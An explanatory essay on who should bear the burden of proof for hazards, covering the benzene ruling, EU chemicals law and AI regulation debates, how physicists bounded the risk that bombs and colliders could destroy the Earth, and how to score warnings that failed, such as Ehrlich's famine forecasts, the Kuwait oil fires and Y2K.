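Legislators and judges have had to assign the burden of proof for hazards while philosophers still disagree about it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that because nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a *significant* risk to health.

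Stevens did not require OSHA to show that any particular worker would probably fall ill. He suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but not a one in a billion chance. The test therefore combines a standard of proof, more likely than not, with a much lower threshold for the risk. This combination can give odd results. If there is a 40% chance that benzene kills 1 in 100 exposed workers and a 60% chance that it kills none, a worker's overall risk is 0.4%, four times Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA would lose, because benzene probably kills none of them. Chappell objects to this kind of reasoning from the most probable model. Stevens softened the test by allowing the agency to use cautious assumptions when interpreting the evidence.

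Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Because of that uncertainty, the old limit stayed in force for another seven years. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates that put the risk at the old limit far above 1 in 1,000.

European chemicals law places the initial burden on companies. Under a 2006 regulation based on the principle "no data, no market", companies generally may not make or import a tonne or more of a chemical per year in the European Union without registering it and submitting safety data. Larger quantities require more data. For most chemicals this is only a burden of production, since registration doesn't certify that a substance is safe, and the authorities still have to make the case for restricting it. Companies have a burden of persuasion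 only for certain especially dangerous substances. To keep using one, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Yampolskiy would give AI developers a much heavier burden of proof than most chemical companies have. He says they must show that a system will be safe at any level of capability, whatever it learns, and wherever and however long people use it. He admits that this is a very high standard, and compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone. The best he hopes for is to show some non-zero probability of safe behaviour, a test that a system with a 1% chance of behaving safely would pass. No system could meet the full standard, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Someone who wants a ban should defend it as one, including its downsides. A burden of proof is more useful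 if a safe product could meet it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue for something closer to the European rule. They value evidence but warn that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They say governments that want evidence-based policy should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

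One objection to their historical comparison is that there was already strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies were resisting that evidence, whereas people who ask for more evidence about AI may sincerely think that little exists. Rishi Bommasani and other computer scientists had asked in 2024 for policy based on scientific evidence of the risks AI adds to those of existing technology, which is hardly a demand for delay.

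The two sides are closer on rules that require companies to test their systems and disclose the results. Such rules are much less of a burden than a ban on releasing a system, so a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify them. They would also help a critic who thinks the risk is low, because developers hold much of the evidence the critic would need to prove it.

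## How physicists answered fears that an experiment could destroy the Earth

Several times since the 1940s, physicists have had to answer a warning that one of their experiments might destroy the Earth. They argued from the laws of physics and from similar events in nature, because they had no past disasters from which to calculate a rate and couldn't run the experiment to find out whether it was safe. They published enough of their reasoning for other people to find mistakes in it.

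### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react together, releasing heat that would set off more reactions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in a 1946 report. Such a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so they calculated both rates. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, assuming, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". They still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and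 lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, apparently gave a different account. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the 1946 argument convincing but can't see how anyone could have got a probability from it. Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton gave other physicists no way to check his figure, whereas they could check the comparison of gains and losses.

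### Three fears about a collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which makes gold nuclei collide at nearly the speed of light. *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possible disaster, involving objects called strangelets, which he thought "not plausible". Reporters took up the story. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for a delay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, the rival European laboratory.

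Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three fears. The first was the black hole. A mass M inside a radius R becomes a black hole when

2GM/Rc² = 1

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. They supposed that all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest region it could occupy, which exaggerates the danger, and still got only 10⁻²². This assumes that gravity follows its familiar law at very short distances. Wilczek's letter had also relied on theoretical assumptions, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined them. Physicists had to answer the question again for the next large collider.

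The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The Brookhaven panel thought theory alone couldn't give a compelling limit here, so they turned to cosmic rays, the fast nuclei that fly through space and sometimes hit one another. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the region from which the effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed us, the chance that RHIC would do so was at most about:

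2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The 10⁴⁷ collisions were between iron nuclei. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two gold nuclei are about 10¹⁰ times rarer, which raises the limit for gold to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets caused the most concern. A strangelet is a small lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter, and it might be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that such a strangelet might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself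 with electrons as an ordinary nucleus does.

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in large amounts, small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage, RHIC must be able to make them, and they must have a negative charge. The panel thought each condition unlikely, and compared making a strangelet in a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. They also estimated how often particles would clump together in the right way. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra proton or similar particle makes a clump about 50 times rarer, and the panel took each strange quark to make it another 5 times rarer. One dangerous strangelet they considered would have 20 such particles and 22 strange quarks. Clumps of two form in about every collision, so 18 particles remain to be added:

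(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This figure depends on the theory of how clumps form. The panel also considered a more speculative way to make strangelets, in which a hot cloud of quarks sheds its other quarks as it cools. The panel gave reasons for thinking this wouldn't work at RHIC but didn't estimate its probability.

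### Letting nature do the experiment

Cosmic rays seemed to offer an answer that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere to block them, so they have been hitting the iron in its surface for about five billion years, and the Moon hasn't turned into strange matter.

Dar and colleagues found a possible flaw in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest and survive. The Moon might therefore have survived only because any strangelets made there broke up.

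Physicists looked for natural head-on collisions. Cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet in space while travelling in opposite directions. Any slow strangelets these collisions made would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed new stars. The strangelets would then consume those stars from inside, and the result should look much like a supernova.

Let p be the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. From the number of heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, they calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, and the strangelets had 10¹⁰ years to accumulate, so the number of stars destroyed each year would be:

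2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶p ÷ 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶p

Astronomers see fewer than about 5 supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. The three physicists thought astronomers would have noticed a new kind of supernova half as common. On that assumption, there could be at most 0.0025 strangelet supernovae a year, and p could be at most 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

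This argument has a loophole too, as Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge. If strangelets decayed after, say, a thousandth of a second, one made at RHIC would have time to come to rest and start absorbing nuclei, but one made in space would disappear long before it reached a star. The supernova limit would then not apply to RHIC.

The limit from the Moon also depends heavily on which collisions can make strangelets. The panel counted about 10²⁸ lunar collisions between iron nuclei at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. After allowing for strangelets that break up, that count limits the ten-year risk to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. At RHIC's energy the panel counted only 2 × 10²² collisions, which limits the risk to 10⁻⁵ with the same allowance. If strangelets require both RHIC's energy and a nucleus as heavy as gold, the count falls to 2 × 10¹⁷. If the limit weakens in proportion, it rises to about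 1 and no longer constrains the risk.

The panel complained that no limit is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics in search of a worst case. They have a point, since anyone can invent a strangelet with the properties needed to escape detection, and inventing it doesn't make it more likely to exist. But rejecting these loopholes as physically implausible relies on theory, and the evidence from the Moon and supernovae was meant to reassure people who didn't want to rely on theory.

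### Kent's objection to the early bounds

Kent asked whether limits of this size would be reassuring even if correct. He multiplied each probability by 6 billion, about the world's population at the time, to get the expected number of deaths.

| Evidence | Main assumption | Limit on the ten-year risk | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron collisions at lower energies can make strangelets | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
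| Supernovae | Strangelets last until they enter a star, then destroy it quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae | The same, but the destruction may take billions of years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron collisions can make strangelets, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Adrian Kent thought it clear that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Society usually treats a small chance of an enormous loss as at least as bad as the expected loss, so a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of destroying the Earth, which amounts to about 120 expected deaths, should not have been acceptable either. Keeping the expected deaths below one would require a risk below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

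In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of disaster still left "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the panel had made this mistake. On the assumptions behind that limit, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Its survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the chance that they made none would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

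Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they said their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that time, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would allow one expected disaster, and about a 63% chance of at least one.

To find an acceptable risk, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then supposed that humanity would otherwise survive for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living a century. That adds up to 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times his earlier count, and would lower the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He admitted that this step was controversial.

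The panel withdrew their reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them. In their revised report they declined to say what risk would be acceptable and said they relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it. Alvaro De Rújula was less willing to give way, telling *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

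He might have had a better objection in mind, that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it. If astronomers' observations show only that the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, 120 is the largest expected number of deaths consistent with those observations, and the true risk may be zero. Kent says this himself. He was criticizing one argument for RHIC's safety and left open whether the theoretical arguments were good enough on their own.

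He also answered some objections to his standard. One was that he ignored the benefits of research. He agreed that these might justify taking a risk, but said they couldn't make it negligible, which is how the public had heard it described. Another was the "asteroid test", by which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. He saw no reason why an unavoidable danger should justify adding an avoidable one. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year, we would not excuse it on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

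### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Some of these arguments have a problem that better data about cosmic rays would not solve. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. Suppose one theory says no planet is ever destroyed, and another says 999 out of every 1,000 have been destroyed by now. Any observer will see an intact planet in either case. On this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the Earth's survival gives us no reason to prefer the safer theory.

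Vacuum decay is the clearest example because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive to report it. The figure of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The Moon's survival is similarly weak evidence of safety if its destruction would have killed everyone on Earth. Distant supernovae avoid this problem because people on Earth would survive to see them.

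Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this bias by basing their limit on when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* calls this a fundamental error. If observers take four billion years to evolve, their planet must survive that long whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would therefore reduce the number of observers on early and late planets in the same proportion, and we could not infer the frequency of catastrophes from the Earth's late formation. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for a catastrophe that is as likely to prevent a planet from forming as to destroy one that already exists. Vacuum decay seems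 to qualify, since it would destroy a cloud of gas as thoroughly as a planet. But Tegmark and Bostrom also meant to cover hostile robots that colonise space, which would presumably prefer a finished planet to waiting billions of years for one to form.

The same bias affects the study of natural disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) warns that we can't use the Earth's past alone to judge how much catastrophes matter on habitable planets in general. If the Earth had suffered much worse ones, there might be nobody here to study them.

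### Black holes, white dwarfs and neutron stars

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, revived the fear of black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, which might allow the LHC to make tiny black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives three arguments that these would be harmless. Each later argument is designed to work even if the earlier ones fail.

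Physicists first argued that the black holes would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, as Stephen Hawking's work predicted. Parts of his original derivation rest on doubtful assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would stop a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

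Suppose that black holes don't evaporate. Most of those made at the LHC or by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge. A charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed both. A fast neutral black hole can pass straight through the Earth, so a black hole could be dangerous when made at the LHC but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it lost its charge. But black holes lose their charge through a quantum process that relies on much the same principles as Hawking's evaporation, so it is hard to see how one could happen without the other.

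The third argument supposes that a stable, neutral black hole forms anyway. How fast it would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (20 billionths of a metre), the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more, the Earth might not last that long. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, can stop even fast neutral black holes. If the distance were more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers know of some that have lasted a billion years or more. Their survival therefore rules out every distance large enough to put the Earth in danger.

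The two physicists assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the dead stars. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. They relied as little as possible on what happens near the black hole itself. To grow large, a black hole must pull in matter from much farther away, where experiments have tested the physics well. The evidence from dead stars also avoids observation selection, because people would have survived to notice if those stars were missing.

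In "Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes" (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes, without giving a number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far larger than the estimated probability.

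### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument for safety is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Its authors have calculated P(X|A), because their number is right only if their argument is. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is:

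10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the calculated 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is mistaken. Even if a refined calculation gave 10⁻⁴⁰, the probability would still be about one in a million. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. An engineer who puts a dam's chance of failure at 10% doesn't need to worry about an extra one in a million.

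A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that scientists would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They divide the mistakes into three kinds: a wrong theory, a wrong model of the particular case, and a wrong calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

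The strangelet argument from supernovae takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the limit it sets on the risk, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. RHIC had also been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observation selection. Even if their replacement limit is mistaken, they found a gap in an argument that many physicists had already read.

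Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, supposing for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They said nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

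P(X|not A) is the hardest number in the formula to justify. Even if the supernova calculation contained a mistake, the theoretical reasons for doubting that RHIC could make strangelets would remain. Someone who considers those reasons strong might put the chance of disaster given a mistake at one in a billion rather than one in a thousand. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, the second term of the formula would then be 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶. People who cite the formula against an experiment and people who want to run the experiment both need to defend their figures for P(X|not A).

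Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives us no reason to fear dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Without any known mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This argument is harder to apply to colliders, because someone has described a mechanism, even if an improbable one. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument might be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the report's 10⁻⁹ at face value and only a 10% chance that 10⁻⁶ is right, the average would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

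### When a second argument lowers the floor

A second safety argument can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the second argument lowers the floor on the estimated risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Four such arguments would lower it to 10⁻¹⁵, about the level Kent derived from the rules on nuclear waste. A single argument could reach that level only if disaster would still be extremely improbable when the argument was flawed.

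The benefit is much smaller if the arguments share a weakness. Suppose one in ten flaws in the first argument is a mistake about basic physics that also ruins the second. Both then fail about one time in 10,000, and the floor falls only to 10⁻⁷. A third and fourth argument that depended on the same physics would hardly lower it further. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the limits from the Moon and the supernovae required theoretical assumptions about strangelets and so might fail for the same reason as the theoretical arguments.

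Sometimes a disaster is less likely because the conditions for it depend on the same physics. Jaffe and colleagues say that if the forces between quarks were strong enough to give strangelets a negative charge, they would also tend to break strange matter apart. An error in the theory that made one of the four conditions more likely would thus make another less likely. Similarly, if the quantum principles behind Hawking's evaporation were wrong, black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably also keep their charge, and cosmic rays would have shown long ago whether they were dangerous. The evidence from dead stars is more useful still, because it doesn't depend on black holes evaporating or keeping their charge.

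Deliberately looking for flaws can also make them less likely to remain. Ord and colleagues suggest that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kent made a similar proposal in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He observed that scientists in ordinary research dismiss an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and that this habit is dangerous when an error of one in a million matters. Brookhaven had instead asked a single panel to do all the work in a few weeks, and an outsider had to point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth was not a comfortable margin.

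## When a warning can be said to have failed

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Earth is still here. Anyone who said the collider was certain to destroy it was wrong. But a physicist who gave disaster a one in a million chance expected the Earth to survive almost as confidently as one who gave it no chance, so its survival is little evidence for one estimate over the other. Whether a probabilistic warning failed depends on how much probability the warner and the critic each assigned to what happened.

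### Scoring a warning against its rival

Suppose an engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and a critic gives it 0.1%. Ten years later the dam is still standing. She had given that outcome a probability of 90% and he had given it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is:

0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

After a decade without a failure, someone who had trusted the engineer and the critic equally should be about 53% confident that the critic had the better figure. If the dam had failed, the odds would have been 100 to 1 in the engineer's favour. The critic therefore gains a little credibility in almost every decade but would lose far more if the dam failed.

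If they make the same two forecasts about each of twenty dams and all twenty hold, the evidence favors the critic by 1.11²⁰, or about 8 to 1. That is fairly good evidence, though if the engineer's 10% is right, there is still a 12% chance that all twenty hold. If nineteen hold and one fails, the evidence favors the engineer by about 14 to 1. These figures assume that the dams fail independently. If all the dams are on one river and only a great flood would break them, seeing twenty hold is little more evidence than seeing one hold.

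A more confident warning is easier to refute. If the engineer had given a 90% chance of failure, a single dam that held would have favoured the critic by about 10 to 1, more than the twenty dams did.

Scoring forecasts over many events requires a rule that doesn't reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a rule counts a failure as 1 and no failure as 0, and penalises an engineer by the distance between her forecast and the result. If she believes the chance of failure is 10% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she says 0%, it is only 0.1. The Brier score squares the distance, which makes her expected penalty 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.1 for saying 0%. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can never expect to do better than by stating the probability they believe.

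Another proper rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Two forecasters' scores then differ by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the comparison of the engineer and her critic already follows this rule. People who ask only whether the predicted disaster happened are using something closer to the improper rule, and they will usually favor whoever said it couldn't happen.

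Scoring a warning also requires a deadline and a resolution rule, an agreed way to decide whether the event has happened. No amount of waiting can refute "This dam will fail one day." A warning can also cover too wide a range of outcomes. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who led the US Senate's work on the year-2000 computer problem, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. He may have been describing his uncertainty honestly, but almost any outcome would have fitted what he said.

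Some warnings are precise enough to fail before the date they name. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits a forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on that date. The forecast had already failed by 2020, for which the curve gives more than 25 billion people, over three times the real number.

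### Ehrlich's famines and a bet on metals

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." According to Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, not hundreds of millions, and the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

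The *New York Times* wrote in its obituary of Paul Ehrlich that his predictions had "proved premature". The *Los Angeles Times* column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) objects to that word, and it is right about the famines. A forecast of famines in the 1970s was false by 1980, whatever happens later. Someone who still expects the famines can set a new date, but that is a new forecast that needs its own support. The encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb* quotes Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who worked on the book with him, as later admitting that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing".

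Ehrlich defended himself by saying *The Population Bomb* offered scenarios, not predictions. He told OpenMind, a science website run by the bank BBVA, that slower population growth and the Green Revolution in farming had helped avert the famines. Growth did slow, from 2.09% a year in 1968 to 1.05% in 2020. But he had ruled out this excuse in advance by writing that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

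Paul Ehrlich's most mocked remark is weak evidence against him. In a 1971 speech he said he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Taken literally, that puts the chance of England's disappearance at 50% or more. If his estimate was 50% and a critic's was 0.1%, England's survival was only about twice as likely on the critic's estimate as on his.

A more sympathetic obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, calls Ehrlich's warnings overstated but at least plausible at the time. That may excuse him for expecting famine, but not for being certain that nobody could prevent it. His certainty mattered because he used it in *The Population Bomb* to argue for population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. The Los Angeles Times column quotes the journalist Charles Mann as saying that officials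 in several countries went on to sterilise millions of people, often coercively.

Many people think a bet settled whether Paul Ehrlich's warnings of scarcity had failed. In 1980 he accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they bet on the price of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay any rise in the total price by 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay any fall. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

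The famine forecast had only a rough deadline and resolution rule. Simon and Ehrlich's bet had exact ones, but it was about metal prices. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. Simon's win in one decade is therefore weak evidence that metals generally get cheaper, and even weaker evidence about hunger. If these metals became more expensive in most decades of a century in which food production outgrew population, their prices are a poor guide to famine, whether they rise or fall.

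### The smoke over Kuwait

During the Gulf War, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The first were burning by 22 January 1991, when the astronomer Carl Sagan said on American television that the effects would be much like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which led to "the year without a summer". He feared starvation, especially in South Asia. Zimmer (1992) explained in *Discover* that Sagan and his colleagues Paul Crutzen and Richard Turco thought sunlight would heat the black smoke and lift it high into the atmosphere, where it might cool the Tibetan plateau enough to stop the summer monsoon, on which farmers from India to Thailand depend.

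Other scientists made rival forecasts. Richard Small, at a Californian think tank, expected less smoke and thought most of it would rise only about two miles. British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected pollution similar to that on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

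In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992), Hobbs and Radke reported measurements of the smoke taken from two aircraft in May and June 1991. They never found it above 6 km, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there. The fires produced about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions. The smoke was also paler than expected, partly because it contained salt, and clouds and rain washed it out of the air within days. Hobbs and Radke concluded that its effects on the global climate were insignificant.

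The Gulf itself did suffer. Smoke absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight in places, which makes the comparison with Los Angeles seem too mild. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F below normal. Zimmer concluded that everyone had been wrong in some way, but some errors were much larger than others. The monsoon came, and the British and German forecasts were close to what happened.

Sagan could not have defended his forecast by saying that firefighters had prevented the harm to Asia. They put out the last fire in November 1991, much sooner than the three years some early estimates had allowed, but about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day were still burning when the aircraft flew, and the smoke stayed low anyway.

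It is harder to say how badly Sagan scored, because he gave no number and said only that the harm seemed to be "in the cards". If he meant 90%, the quiet monsoon favours a critic who said 0.1% over him by 10 to 1. If he meant 30%, it favours the critic by 1.4 to 1. Turco complained that television drops all the contingencies and leaves a scientist stuck with a single prediction, but Sagan could have stated a probability in a few seconds.

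### Why the year 2000 is harder to judge

Early programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might take the year to be 1900. Many people expected widespread failures. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which reported that figure in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged that the effort had been justified. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money was wasted. He had also said so before the date, and had recommended that most organisations simply repair systems when they failed.

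A quiet night alone can't show whether the warning failed, because the outcome is useful evidence only where people made few repairs. Suppose one person put the chance of serious disruption at 50% without repairs and 2% with them, while a critic put it at 1% either way. Where people made the repairs, a quiet outcome favours the critic by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01 to 1. Where they did not, it favours the critic by about 2 to 1.

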